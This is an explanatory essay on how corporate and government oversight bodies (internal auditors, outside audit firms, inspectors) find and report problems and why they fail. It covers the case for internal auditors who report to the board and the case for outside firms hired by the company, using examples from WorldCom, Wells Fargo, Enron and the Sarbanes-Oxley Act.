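# Independent audit and oversight bodies: how they find and report problems, and why they fail

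## What an oversight body is and what it needs

An oversight body is a person or group whose job is to examine an organization and report on it. Internal auditors do this inside companies, and accounting firms do it from outside. Inspectors general do it within government agencies, and some regulators keep staff at the banks or power plants they supervise. Since 2026 some developers of advanced AI have also let outside researchers assess their models and safety practices from the inside. The word "overseer" covers all of these people, whether they work for the organization, sell it a service or hold their post by law.

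Overseers produce findings, which are conclusions that something is wrong or that the evidence does not support a claim. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Glossary Comparison* (2024) defines a finding slightly more strictly, as a gap between the criteria auditors apply and the condition of what they are examining. An overseer therefore needs a standard as well as facts. For example, if a bicycle takes six metres to stop, that is a finding only if the standard requires a shorter distance.

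### The people in an ordinary company

Suppose a company makes bicycle brakes and has sold its shares on a stock exchange. Its owners are several thousand shareholders, most of whom have never seen the factory. They elect a board of perhaps ten directors, which guides the company's strategy, chooses the chief executive and can replace her. The chief executive and the other senior executives, known as the management, run the company from day to day. Some directors may also be executives. The others, called non-executive directors, mostly have jobs elsewhere and come in for meetings.

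A company's audit committee consists of a few directors, ideally all independent of management. The corporate governance principles published by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, describe the committee's job as overseeing financial reporting and the internal and external auditors. Internal auditors are employees who check whether the company's controls work, such as whether a manager can approve a payment to himself or whether the factory really tests the brakes it marks as tested. The external auditor is an outside firm that gives a yearly opinion on whether the accounts present the company's finances fairly "in all material respects". This opinion does not normally cover whether the brakes were tested.

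Under the OECD's principles, the external auditor answers to the shareholders and owes a duty of care to the company, not to the managers it deals with. The audit committee oversees the auditor's appointment and fee. It also approves any other work the auditor does for the company, because a firm that also sells advice may end up auditing its own advice.

Internal auditors are in a more awkward position. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the board authorizes the appointment and removal of the chief audit executive, who heads internal audit, and the two should meet at least once a year without managers present. But the Institute also considers it leading practice for the chief audit executive to report to the chief executive on administrative matters, and on pay the board only "provides input" to senior management. The brake maker's chief auditor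 therefore reports to both the board and the chief executive, whom she also audits.

Governments use overseers who are not hired by the organization they oversee. An inspector general is an official placed by law inside a public agency to investigate it and report to both the agency's head and the legislature. A resident examiner works for a regulator but has a desk at the bank or plant being supervised. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for instance, stations inspectors at the country's operating nuclear power plants, whether or not the plants' managers want them there.

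### Why the board cannot simply ask

Managers know more than the people they answer to, and they write most of what those people read. According to the OECD's principles, non-executive directors do not typically have the same access to information as key managers. At a brake maker, for example, directors get a folder of papers before each meeting. Suppose 4 percent of a batch fails on the test rig. That figure goes from the technician to the line supervisor, then to the plant manager and the head of operations, before it can reach the folder. Everyone on the way has some reason to round it down or leave it out, and nobody has to lie to do so, because a summary always omits something.

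Shareholders know even less, and they have little reason to find out. Someone who owns a thousandth of the company would pay the whole cost of an investigation but get only a thousandth of the benefit, so each shareholder would rather leave it to the others. Economists call this free riding, and the OECD cites it as a reason to let shareholders co-operate.

Kirwan, Redmond and Brennan (2017), in *Information asymmetry is good for effective boards*, argue that non-executive directors are effective because they know less than managers, which puts them in a position to ask useful questions. They have a point, because a director who doesn't know the business has to ask for explanations, and managers sometimes discover that they can't give one. But directors can only ask about things they have some idea of, and they have to rely on the managers' answers unless someone else can inspect the test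 rig.

### Insulation, access and authority

An overseer needs three things to examine the rig and report something useful about it: insulation, access and authority. Insulation protects the overseer's appointment, pay, budget and tenure from the people under examination. Access lets the overseer see records, systems and staff directly, without management choosing what to show. Authority is the power to deliver findings to someone who can act, to publish them, or to stop an activity. Three invented cases at the brake maker suggest that an overseer with only two of these is much less useful than one with all three.

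Suppose a chief auditor has everything she needs except insulation from the people she audits. She can open any file in the company and regularly meets with the audit committee, which listens to her. But the finance director sets her bonus and can dismiss her. She discovers that his department has been booking next quarter's sales early. She has the invoices to prove it, but she tells the committee only that there are "some timing differences", which she intends to monitor.

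Suppose a government inspector has a fixed seven-year term, a salary paid by the state and the power to shut down a plant's production line. He asks for the brake tests, and the plant manager sends a file containing a year of passes. The failures are in another database, which the inspector has never heard of and has no right to search. He certifies the plant in good faith. If anything, his independence makes matters worse, because it leads customers to trust the certificate.

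Finally, suppose a company cannot dismiss an outside engineer and must let her read everything. She finds that the test rig is out of calibration and passes brakes that should fail. Her contract lets her report this only in a confidential memo to the head of engineering, who bought the rig. He thanks her, and the company ships the brakes anyway.

The Institute of Internal Auditors lists situations that may impair an audit unit's independence. Managers may cut the unit's budget until it cannot do its job, restrict its access to records or people, or press auditors to suppress or change findings. The chief audit executive may also lack direct communication with the board.

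### The chance that an overseer makes a difference

In 1981 the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the market's assessment of the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. The literature review *External Audit Quality* calls this definition seminal and adds that the probability depends on the auditor's competence and independence. Roughly, an auditor needs competence to find a breach and independence to report it.

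DeAngelo had in mind auditors whose opinions investors can read. Once such an auditor reports a breach, investors can act for themselves by selling their shares. Many other overseers write for one reader or a handful, and those readers may do nothing. To cover them the definition needs one more probability, the chance that someone acts:

P(problem gets fixed) = P(discovery) × P(report, given discovery) × P(action, given a report)

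Suppose the brake maker has 100 serious problems. Its chief auditor finds 80 of them and reports half of those, or 40. The company acts on a quarter of what she reports, so it fixes 10.

If the company then doubles her staff, and she discovers everything, the result is 1 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The extra staff are expensive, and only two or three more problems in every hundred get fixed. If the company instead keeps her staff the same and doubles the chance of action, from 0.25 to 0.5, the result is 0.20. A probability cannot exceed 1, so improving a factor of 0.8 can raise the product by a quarter at most, while improving a factor of 0.25 can quadruple it. Effort is usually best spent on the weakest factor, which in this example is the chance of action after the report.

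The calculation changes one factor and holds the others fixed. In a real company the others would probably change too, and the formula can't predict in which direction. Once managers learn that findings lead to action, they have more reason to hide evidence. If discovery falls from 0.8 to 0.4 as a result, the product is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10, the same as before the change. But an auditor whose earlier reports were ignored may also report more of what she finds once she sees somebody act on it. If reporting rises to 0.75 and discovery stays at 0.8, the product is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.30.

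An oversight body's authority also depends on its access to information. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their theory, real authority depends on who has the information. The brake maker's audit committee may have the right to reject the accounts and still approve whatever management proposes, because its only figures come from management.

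Whether an audit finds problems also depends on the company being audited. In *A review of archival auditing research*, DeFond and Zhang (2014) define audit quality as greater assurance of high-quality financial reporting, and point out that it depends partly on the company's own characteristics and reporting systems. A good auditor may catch less at a company with disorganized records than a mediocre auditor would at a company with orderly ones.

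Audit quality is also hard to measure, because an audit leaves no record of the problems it missed. In *Measuring Audit Quality*, Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng study audits in which the SEC, the US securities regulator, or private law firms alleged specific deficiencies. They argue that these allegations fit DeAngelo's definition, because the lawyers are claiming that the auditor did not discover a breach or did not report it. This seems reasonable, although it only captures failures that somebody later noticed and thought worth pursuing.

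The formula also leaves out false alarms. It starts from a breach that has already happened, so it doesn't count breaches that managers avoid because they fear the overseer, and these may outnumber the ones she finds.

### When the overseer gains from silence

So far the overseer has either wanted to report problems or been afraid to, but she may also profit from keeping quiet. The economist Jean Tirole published the standard version of this argument in 1986. An earlier draft, his working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), has an example that fits the brake factory. A worker makes pieces, and the owner cannot tell which are faulty. A production engineer takes a sample, counts the faulty pieces and reports the number to the owner. If the engineer earns a flat wage and cannot strike side deals, he has no reason to lie, and the owner learns everything the engineer knows.

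A hidden deal between the worker and the engineer can ruin this arrangement. Suppose an honest report would cost the worker 100 in pay. The worker can offer the engineer 50 to understate the count, leaving both better off at the owner's expense. In Tirole's most extreme case, the engineer's reports become worthless and the owner would do better not to employ him. Tirole expects that the payment will usually take some form other than money, and he argues that long relationships make such deals easier to keep. As evidence, he cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in a French accounting agency and in the state tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their employees. If the owner can observe a result that tracks quality, such as the number of brakes customers return, he can partly remedy the problem by tying the engineer's pay to it.

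The worker can also pay the engineer not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this kind of deal to Tirole's model. It is probably harder to catch, because the engineer can truthfully say he found no faults. So when an overseer finds few problems, the reason may have little to do with skill.

Anyone who appoints an overseer therefore has to ask who could win that person over, and how. There are broadly four views about who should do the job. Some people favour internal auditors who report to the board, because employees know where to look. Others prefer outside firms hired by the company, because these have other clients and a reputation to lose. Others want public inspectors with legal powers, who can enter without the company's permission and do not depend on its money. Others have little faith in any official overseer and would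 rely on insiders who speak up, with protection against retaliation (dismissal, demotion or other punishment for raising a problem), and on liability, the threat that the company will have to pay for the harm it causes.

Many people hold more than one of these views, depending on the risk. The disagreements are mostly about who should choose, pay and dismiss the overseer, how much anyone can see once managers filter information, and who should receive the findings and be able to block them.

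## The case for internal auditors who report to the board

Internal auditors think the best person to examine an organization is usually someone who already works there. An outsider who visits the brake factory for a few weeks a year mostly sees the files that staff bring to the meeting room. An employee knows that the failed tests are in a separate database, and she may know the technician who fills it in. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) argues that auditors build up knowledge of an organization through all their work there, and notes that people sometimes call them the "eyes and ears" of the board.

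A company can fire its internal auditors, so the profession makes the chief auditor accountable to the board instead of to the managers she audits. This is meant to give her an employee's knowledge of the company and more of an outsider's freedom. Proposals for internal audit at AI developers rest on much the same assumption.

### Two bosses

In its 2024 standards, the Institute of Internal Auditors uses "must" for what auditors have to do and "should" or "may" for what it recommends. It has no power over a company's directors, so it lists "essential conditions" that the board and senior managers need to meet for internal audit to work. If the directors refuse one of these, the chief auditor must explain, with examples, what harm the refusal could do. If they still disagree, she should record the directors' reasons and make them available to the outside assessor who must review her department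 at least every five years.

The chief auditor draws up a charter and the board approves it. The charter must state the department's mandate, the scope of its work and its reporting lines, and the Institute suggests that it also cover unrestricted access to data, people and property. This is mostly useful when someone resists an audit. If a plant manager refuses to open a database, for example, the auditor can show him a document that the board has approved.

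The chief auditor reports functionally to the board, which approves her audit plan and budget and hears her results. She reports administratively to the chief executive or another senior manager on matters such as expenses, personnel and performance reviews. The Institute defends the administrative line by arguing that an auditor with a senior boss has the standing to challenge other managers. But it also says her independence may be impaired if, for example, she reports to a finance chief who also runs the treasury department she audits.

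The chief auditor's pay is the weak point in the case for reporting to the board. The IIA's *Two-way Mapping* (2024) compares the 2017 standards with the new ones. The old text includes "approving the remuneration" of the chief auditor as an example of what a board does when the auditor reports to it functionally. Under the new text, the board only gives senior managers its input on pay. The change may be smaller than it looks, because the old wording was an example and not a rule. But it moves away from the insulation from management that the case for internal auditors depends on.

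The rules on talking to the board also keep managers well informed. The Institute considers it leading practice for the chief auditor to meet the board privately every quarter. She should normally tell senior managers about these discussions, unless, for example, they concern wrongdoing by one of those managers. She must also coordinate her department's communications to the board with senior management, and should typically raise any disagreement with them first, so that the board gets an accurate account that includes their view. This is a sensible way to catch an auditor's mistakes before they reach the board, but it also gives a dishonest manager some warning.

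If managers restrict an audit, for instance by withholding records or staff, the auditors must first try to settle the matter with them. If that fails, the chief auditor must report the restriction to the board, and the auditors must explain any limit on the audit's scope in their final report. At least once a year, the chief auditor must also tell the board whether her department is still independent, including any incident that may have compromised its independence and how she responded.

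When she thinks managers have accepted more risk than the company's own limits allow, she similarly raises it with senior management, then with the board. The Institute explicitly says that resolving the risk is not her job. So the standards give internal auditors a good deal of access and some protection, but almost their only power is to tell the board.

### The three lines

The IIA fits these duties into a wider scheme, the Three Lines Model. According to CPA Québec's *Corporate Governance*, it adopted the original version, the "Three Lines of Defense", in 2013 and revised it in 2020. The first line is the people who make and deliver the product and manage the risks that come with it. The second is specialists, such as compliance, security or quality staff, who help them and challenge them on risk. The third is internal audit. At the brake maker, a supervisor tests the brakes, the quality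 department decides how he should test them and monitors whether he does, and the internal auditor checks that the monitoring works.

The IIA describes the model's lines as roles that operate at the same time, not as a sequence of filters that each catch what the last one missed. It cares most about the boundary between the second and third lines. Second-line staff take part in management's decisions, so in the IIA's view they are never fully independent of management, even if they report straight to the board. Internal auditors keep their independence by staying out of those decisions and by not vouching for anything they have recently run. If the brake maker's chief auditor takes over the compliance department for a year, someone else has to audit that department.

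Independence in this scheme depends on accountability to the board, "unfettered access" to people and data, and freedom from interference. But the IIA also says that independence does not mean isolation, and it hopes managers will see the auditor as a "trusted advisor and strategic partner". These aims are in some tension, because auditors who want managers to confide in them have a reason to be agreeable. Over the years, that can lead to capture, in which auditors adopt the outlook of the people they examine.

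### WorldCom

WorldCom, an American telecommunications company that collapsed in 2002, is probably the strongest example in favor of internal audit. Its internal auditors exposed one of the largest accounting frauds in history in about four weeks. Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers (2003), in *Report of Investigation*, reconstructed the events for the company's board, which all three had recently joined. They could not interview the main executives or the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, so much of their account of what the executives said comes from people who heard it.

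WorldCom's largest expense was line costs, the cost of carrying calls and data, much of it owed to other companies for the use of their lines. Management wanted to report these costs at about 42 percent of revenue, but the true figure was typically above 50 percent. From early 2001 the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, had accountants book part of the costs as investment in equipment, under the name "prepaid capacity". A company subtracts an expense from its profit at once but spreads the cost of equipment over years, so this made profit in the current quarter look higher.

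Cynthia Cooper was the vice president in charge of internal audit. Someone from her department attended every audit committee meeting, but in most respects the department reported to Sullivan. Until 2002 it mostly audited operations and left the accounts to Andersen.

Cooper's team came close to the fraud in late 2001, during an audit of capital spending. When Sullivan heard about it, he wrote to the controller, David Myers, that the auditors were "not looking for a comprehensive Capex audit". In December the auditors received a chart that attributed $2.3 billion of spending over nine months to "Corporate", about a third of the company's total. The group that ran WorldCom's entire network had spent $2.9 billion. Glyn Smith, one of Cooper's managers, asked what the corporate projects were. Beresford and colleagues could not establish what answer he got, if any. Shortly afterwards someone revised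 the chart, and the final audit report gave the corporate figure as $174 million, with a footnote saying that "line costs" were excluded. The chart was only background to an audit of something else. One employee also told the investigators that the department wanted to avoid digging in Sullivan's "backyard" while it reported to him.

In late May 2002 Cooper brought forward a follow-up audit and widened it to cover some of the accounting. Her reasons are unclear, but they may have included a former employee's complaints in an article, a letter of inquiry from the SEC, or Sullivan's behaviour in another audit, when by Cooper's account he screamed at her in a rage. On May 29 a member of the capital reporting staff told the auditors that "prepaid capacity" had been running at roughly $800 million a quarter and that he did not understand it. On June 4 Myers emailed Cooper to ask what there was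 to audit, since the company was spending "nothing, in relative terms".

About a week later Cooper told Sullivan she was trying to reconcile a $3 billion difference. He said it came from line costs that the company had booked as assets, and asked her to wait until the third quarter and to audit only the second quarter's numbers, because management needed to "clean up" some things first. She carried on. Gene Morse, a manager on her team, got into the computerized journal and found the entries quickly, because they were enormous and in round numbers.

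On June 17 Cooper and Smith went from office to office asking about the entries. The accountant who had made one of the entries did not know what it was for and sent them to her superiors. Her director claimed not to know what prepaid capacity was and sent them to Myers. Myers admitted that he had no support for the entries and said he would not create any.

Cooper had already gone over Sullivan's head before this admission. Early in the audit she had told Max Bobbitt, who chaired the audit committee, and Farrell Malone, the lead partner at KPMG, which had just replaced Andersen as outside auditor. Both encouraged her to continue but wanted more information before going to the full committee. On the morning of June 20 Sullivan asked Bobbitt to hold off for the rest of the week while he looked for other costs he could move in the same way. Bobbitt refused, and the committee met that day.

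The directors could have sided with Sullivan. He argued that the costs would produce revenue later, which seemed reasonable to some directors without accounting training, and a few thought KPMG did not understand the industry. The committee gave him the weekend to write a defence. At a second meeting, on June 24, KPMG rejected his theory, and Andersen withdrew its opinion on the 2001 accounts. The company dismissed Sullivan, Myers resigned, and on June 25 WorldCom announced that it had wrongly moved $3.852 billion of line costs into asset accounts. It filed for bankruptcy within a month, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that July. Investigators later identified more than $9 billion in false entries.

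The WorldCom case gives internal auditors a strong argument about access. The company's finance staff had repeatedly refused Andersen access to the computerized general ledger, where Morse found the entries. Andersen should have complained to the audit committee, and Beresford and colleagues found no sign that it did. But Andersen had audited the company throughout the fraud, while Cooper's department had barely started to look at financial questions when it found serious problems in two of its first audits.

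The case gives less support to the argument about insulation. Accountants in several departments had known about the entries for more than a year, and some had refused to make them. None of them appears to have gone to internal audit before April 2002. Staff in one group told the investigators that they had nowhere to complain, because they understood that internal audit reported to Sullivan. One senior manager had never heard of the internal audit department.

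Beresford and colleagues concluded that Cooper's team succeeded despite four weaknesses in its structure. It reported to the finance chief for many purposes, and it had not been auditing the accounts. The audit committee, which met for only three to five hours a year, did little to set the team's priorities or follow up on its findings. The team was also far too small. WorldCom had one internal auditor for every 3,111 employees, compared with one for every 1,639 at other telecommunications companies.

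Luck played a part too. The chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, who had dominated the board for years, had resigned in April. A new outside auditor had just arrived and had no past opinions to defend. It is hard to say whether Cooper would have got the same hearing a year earlier. The committee chairman's support protected her in June 2002, but nothing in the company's structure guaranteed it.

### How often managers lean on auditors

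Pressure on internal auditors does not seem to be limited to companies like WorldCom, whose reporting line was bad by the profession's own standards. In 2015 Larry Rittenberg, an emeritus professor at the University of Wisconsin, and Patricia Miller, a partner at the accounting firm Deloitte, published a study of political pressure on internal audit. They surveyed 494 chief auditors in North America, according to the Journal of Accountancy, and followed up with some interviews. Accounting Today's *Corporate Pressure Threatens Objectivity of Internal Auditors* reports that 54.7 percent of the chief auditors had been directed at least once to omit or change an important finding, 49.0 percent had been told to stay out of a high-risk area, and 31.5 percent had been told to work in a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against somebody.

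Those numbers are high, but they need careful interpretation. "At least once" covers a whole career, and chief auditors who had faced pressure may have been more willing to respond. The percentages also count orders whether or not the auditor obeyed, so they include any auditor who refused and went straight to her committee. The interviews raise more doubt about the profession's view, because they suggest that the board is sometimes part of the problem. The Journal of Accountancy reported that Rittenberg partly blamed ineffective audit committees. He also described pressure not to tell certain people about a finding, so that they could later deny having known. Miller lists a chief auditor who was threatened with the loss of future jobs if the audit continued, and a board can't do much about that kind of threat.

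The IIA's *Ethics and Pressure*, from the same year, draws on a much larger survey of 14,518 people in 166 countries, about a quarter of them chief auditors. CFO reported that 23 percent said someone had directed them to suppress or significantly change a finding they believed to be valid, and another 11 percent preferred not to answer. Rittenberg, who also wrote this report, added the two into a "pressure score" of 34 percent, which is best read as an upper limit because people skip questions for many reasons.

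According to Accounting Today's *Internal auditors confront ethical pressures*, 29 percent of chief auditors had experienced pressure, compared with 20 percent of junior staff, although junior staff were also more likely to decline to answer. This is roughly what one would expect if managers put pressure on the person who signs the report. The gap between this 29 percent and the 55 percent in the North American survey probably comes from differences in the samples and the wording of the questions, and it is a reason not to rely heavily on either figure.

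The profession requires every chief auditor to run a programme that checks the quality of the department's work. The IIA's *Internal Audit Quality Assurance and Improvement* reports that in 2015 only 34 percent said they fully complied. Many of those who fell short did not tell their audit committees, though a board that relies on a direct line to its auditor would presumably want to know.

### Independence and competence

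The surveys give little evidence on whether a good reporting line makes the company's accounts any better. Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*. They divided the quality of an internal audit department into two parts: competence, which is its ability to prevent or detect misstatements, and independence, which is its inclination to report them to the audit committee or the outside auditor. They hypothesized that each is of little use without the other.

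The reasoning resembles DeAngelo's definition of audit quality, which combines the chance that an auditor discovers a problem with the chance that the auditor reports it. A department with a 0.2 chance of finding a given problem and a 0.2 chance of reporting what it finds reports 4 problems in every 100. If the company hires better auditors and raises the chance of finding a problem to 0.8, the department reports 16. Raising only the chance of reporting to 0.8 has the same effect. If the company raises both, the department reports 64.

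Abbott and colleagues tested this idea with survey answers for the 2009 financial year from 189 chief internal auditors at companies in the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American firms. They measured competence by the average hourly rate in the department's budget and used separate measures of independence. The results supported the hypothesis that internal audit monitored financial reporting effectively only where it was both competent and independent.

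The result supports the profession's standards, which require both skill and reporting to the board, and suggests that changing the reporting line alone is not enough. But an hourly rate is a crude measure of skill, and companies that pay their auditors well and let them report to the board may be better run in other ways that would improve their accounts anyway. The study also covers only financial reporting, where auditors can compare the figures with settled rules. We can only guess whether the result applies to brake safety, or to risks that nobody has yet written standards for.

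Much also depends on the directors who receive the auditors' reports. A 2017 study by Kim and Klein, cited in an IIA research summary, examined the rules that first required listed companies to have audit committees of a minimum size and independence. It found no evidence that investors valued the rules or that the quality of financial reporting improved. Many companies may already have had good committees, and others may have complied only on paper, so this doesn't show that audit committees are useless. But it suggests that a regulator cannot make a committee attentive by specifying who sits on it.

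### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, is a harder case for the profession than WorldCom, because its internal auditors already reported to the board. The bank pushed branch staff to meet sales targets, and many opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The scandal broke in 2016, but the *Los Angeles Times* had described the practice in December 2013, so the auditors did not need to find hidden records to know where to look.

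The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main regulator, set out its case against three former executives in *News Release 2025-3* (2025), and the case follows the three lines quite closely. Claudia Russ Anderson was the risk officer for the division that ran the branches, a second-line job. The OCC found that from 2013 to 2016 she did not credibly challenge the bank's incentive pay, repeatedly downplayed the misconduct and failed to escalate "known or obvious risks". It also found that she gave its examiners false, incomplete or misleading information in 2015.

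Internal audit exists partly to catch a second line that behaves like this. David Julian, the chief auditor for seven years, reported to the audit committee of the bank's board, and Paul McLinko was his executive audit director. An administrative law judge determined that the two men had failed to plan and manage audits properly, according to Texas Ally's *$18.5M in fines imposed on former Wells Fargo execs prove elusive*. If the judge was right, that would explain why the reporting line did not help. A direct line to the board is useful only if the auditor has something to report. Cooper made a very good finding despite a poor reporting line. Julian could have told the committee anything without going through a finance chief, but his department first had to plan an audit to examine why staff were opening the accounts.

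The OCC's attempt to hold the auditors personally responsible then mostly failed. It first sought $2 million from Julian and raised that to $7 million after he refused to settle, according to American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off*. The judge recommended fining Julian $7 million and McLinko $1.5 million and, as Banking Dive reported, banning Julian from banking. In January 2025 the OCC's acting head imposed both fines but issued personal cease and desist orders instead of the ban.

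Both men appealed to a federal court. McLinko's lawyer told Banking Dive that judges "who don't work for the agency" would finally hear the case. The agency, under new leadership, settled in April 2025 before the court ruled. Julian agreed to pay $100,000 and McLinko $50,000 (OCC, 2025). Neither man admitted wrongdoing, and the cease and desist orders stayed in place. The agency had fined Russ Anderson $10 million but later settled with her without payment, American Banker reported in *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*.

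The settlements are weak evidence of whether the audits were negligent, because a new administration may have been less interested in pursuing the case and the judge's rulings had drawn harsh criticism. But they do little to enforce the profession's view of what auditors should do. The surveys suggest that a chief auditor who confronts management risks her job. At Wells Fargo, the two auditors whom the regulator accused of missing the bank's largest problem paid $150,000 between them, nine years after the scandal broke.

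## The case for outside auditors hired by the company

Cynthia Cooper worked for WorldCom, and a hostile executive could have ended her career there. An outside auditor risks less. If the brake maker drops its audit firm, the partner in charge loses a client but keeps his job, and the firm has hundreds of other clients. He also learns things from other clients that the factory's own staff may not know. After auditing a dozen other parts makers, he has a fair idea of how much such companies set aside for faulty products, so a figure that everyone at the brake maker considers normal may look far too low to him.

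An audit firm also has a reputation to lose. Companies pay for its signature because investors trust it. Linda DeAngelo argued in her 1981 paper on audit quality that a firm with many clients has more to lose by hiding a problem at one of them.

Suppose the brake audit earns the firm a profit of $1 million a year, and its other clients bring in $400 million. The client's finance director threatens to change auditors unless the firm approves false accounts. If the firm gives in, there is a 2 percent chance that somebody exposes it and a quarter of its other clients leave. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.25 × $400 million, or $2 million a year, which is twice what the firm gains by keeping the account. A firm whose other clients bring in only $10 million would expect to lose $50,000 a year, so it might well approve the accounts.

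Investors who relied on false accounts can also sue the auditor, which gives auditors a financial reason not to sign them. KPMG's rejection of Scott Sullivan's accounting at WorldCom fits this argument, though KPMG was a new auditor and had less to lose by objecting.

The calculation is weak because it treats the firm as one person. The partner in charge of the brake audit may owe most of his income and standing to that client, while the $400 million belongs mostly to his colleagues, so he may be better off signing.

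### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, a Houston energy trader, was the seventh-largest company in the United States before it went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. For 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. An Andersen partner called Enron the firm's largest engagement in Houston.

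Enron hid losses through entities called Raptors. These promised to compensate Enron if some of its investments fell in value, so Enron could offset its losses on the investments by reporting gains on the promises. But the Raptors belonged to LJM2, a partnership that Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, had set up and ran. They also depended on Enron's own shares to pay, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. When its share price fell along with the investments, the Raptors could not keep their promises.

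Carl Bass worked in Andersen's Professional Standards Group, which advised the firm's other auditors on difficult questions. He began objecting to Enron's accounting in 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999*. His emails criticized the use of Enron's stock to back its contracts, and he questioned a $50 million gain that Enron wanted to show on a deal with the video-rental chain Blockbuster. Federal prosecutors later alleged that the Enron audit team went against accounting methods that Andersen's specialists had approved.

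Andersen took Carl Bass off Enron matters in 2001 after Enron complained about him. "Client sees need to replace Carl", an Andersen executive wrote in a note quoted in Fox News's *Andersen Whistleblower Was Removed*. Bass testified at Andersen's trial that he had already lost his audit duties on an Enron subsidiary in 1999 because the company found him "too rule-oriented" (Fox News, *Andersen Partner Duncan Pushed the Rules*). He said it upset him that a client was telling the firm whom its auditors could consult. David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron account, said he had appealed on Bass's behalf.

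Andersen's arrangement was sensible in principle, because Bass advised on Enron without depending on it for his income. In DeAngelo's terms, the firm did discover the problem, but the finding went no further than the partners who wanted to keep the client. The Texas board that licenses accountants later revoked Bass's licence over his work as an Enron auditor, a decision still in dispute nearly a decade after the company's collapse, according to the Associated Press' *Accountants, Texas Board Still at Odds Over Enron*.

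On August 15, 2001, Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, wrote to the chairman, Kenneth Lay, that the company might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". She also met him and urged him to keep Andersen and Vinson & Elkins, a law firm that had worked on some of the transactions, out of any inquiry because of their conflicts of interest. Lay responded with an inquiry by Vinson & Elkins, assisted by Andersen. Watkins's evidence to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in *The Financial Collapse of Enron* (2002) made this public. On August 20 she also telephoned someone at Andersen, who passed her concerns to senior managers there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Exec Warned Auditors on Practices*.

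The lawyers agreed not to second-guess Andersen's accounting advice. In a letter to Enron's general counsel dated October 15, which Baird and Picker (2002) reproduce in *Enron*, they advised that Enron did not need a wider independent investigation. The next day Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million.

Max Hendrick, the partner who signed the letter, defended the inquiry at Lay's trial and said it had found no evidence that Enron sought to retaliate against Watkins, according to the Herald-Standard's *Outside law firm probed complaints*. Watkins testified that she learned months later that her job had been at risk. The lawyers may have done everything Enron asked, but Enron had asked them not to examine the accounting, which was the subject of her complaint.

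Enron's board then appointed a special committee under William Powers, a law school dean. Its February 2002 report supported Watkins's analysis of the Raptors and criticized both firms. Andersen's C.E. Andrews called the report "nothing more than a self-review" that shifted blame away from the directors, according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). His objection had some merit, but it applied at least as well to the inquiry Andersen had assisted.

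By then Andersen's staff had destroyed Enron documents, and when plea talks with the Justice Department broke down, prosecutors charged the firm with obstruction of justice (Brickey 2003, *Andersen's Fall from Grace*). Clients left, a jury convicted the firm in June 2002, and it stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, when almost nothing was left of the firm.

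The threat to a firm's reputation was real, but it did not change what the Enron team did. The partners in Houston probably thought exposure was unlikely, and they would bear only part of the damage. Andersen was punished for shredding documents, so the punishment was only loosely tied to the quality of the audit. Its collapse left only four very large audit firms, which makes it harder for a government to let another one fail. When KPMG admitted in 2005 to selling fraudulent tax shelters, prosecutors let it pay $456 million and stay in business.

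### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, *Public Law 107–204* (2002), in response to the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Several of its provisions correspond closely to failures at Enron.

*Hiring and complaints (section 301).* The audit committee, rather than management, must appoint, pay and oversee the outside auditor, and every member must be independent of management (Center for Audit Quality, 2021). The committee must also have a procedure for complaints about accounting, including anonymous ones from employees, and may hire its own lawyers at the company's expense. Under these rules, Watkins could have gone straight to the directors, and they could have chosen a law firm with no stake in the findings. Other parts of the Act protect employees who report fraud.

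*Consulting (sections 201 and 202).* An auditor may not provide certain services to a listed client, including keeping its books, designing its financial computer systems, valuing its assets, running its internal audit and taking on management functions. It may still sell tax advice and some other services if the audit committee approves them in advance. The case for this ban is less clear than the Enron scandal suggests. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no sign that auditors who earned larger consulting fees from a client were less willing to warn that it might fail.

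*Rotation (sections 203 and 207).* The partner who leads an audit and the one who reviews it must step aside after five years. Duncan had led the Enron audit since 1997, so he would have reached the limit only as the company was collapsing. Congress also ordered the Government Accountability Office to study whether companies should have to change audit firms. In 2003 the office doubted that this was the most efficient way to make auditors more independent. A company can still keep the same firm indefinitely.

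*Reports to the committee (section 204).* The auditor must tell the audit committee about the client's most important accounting policies and any alternatives it has discussed with managers, including the one it prefers. Of the Act's provisions, this probably comes closest to addressing Carl Bass's situation. But the firm reports its own preference, so the committee may never learn that the audit team overruled an expert.

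Section 206 bars a firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or senior finance officers worked on the company's audit for the firm within the past year. Section 103 requires auditors to keep their working papers for at least seven years and a second partner to approve each audit report.

*Inspection (sections 101 to 109).* Accounting firms had previously reviewed one another. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to register, inspect and discipline them. Under the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, as amended, the board is a non-profit corporation outside the government. The SEC appoints its five full-time members, exactly two of whom must be, or have been, certified accountants. Most of its money comes from a fee on listed companies, proportional to their market value, so it does not depend on the audit firms or on yearly grants from Congress. But the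 SEC has to approve its budget.

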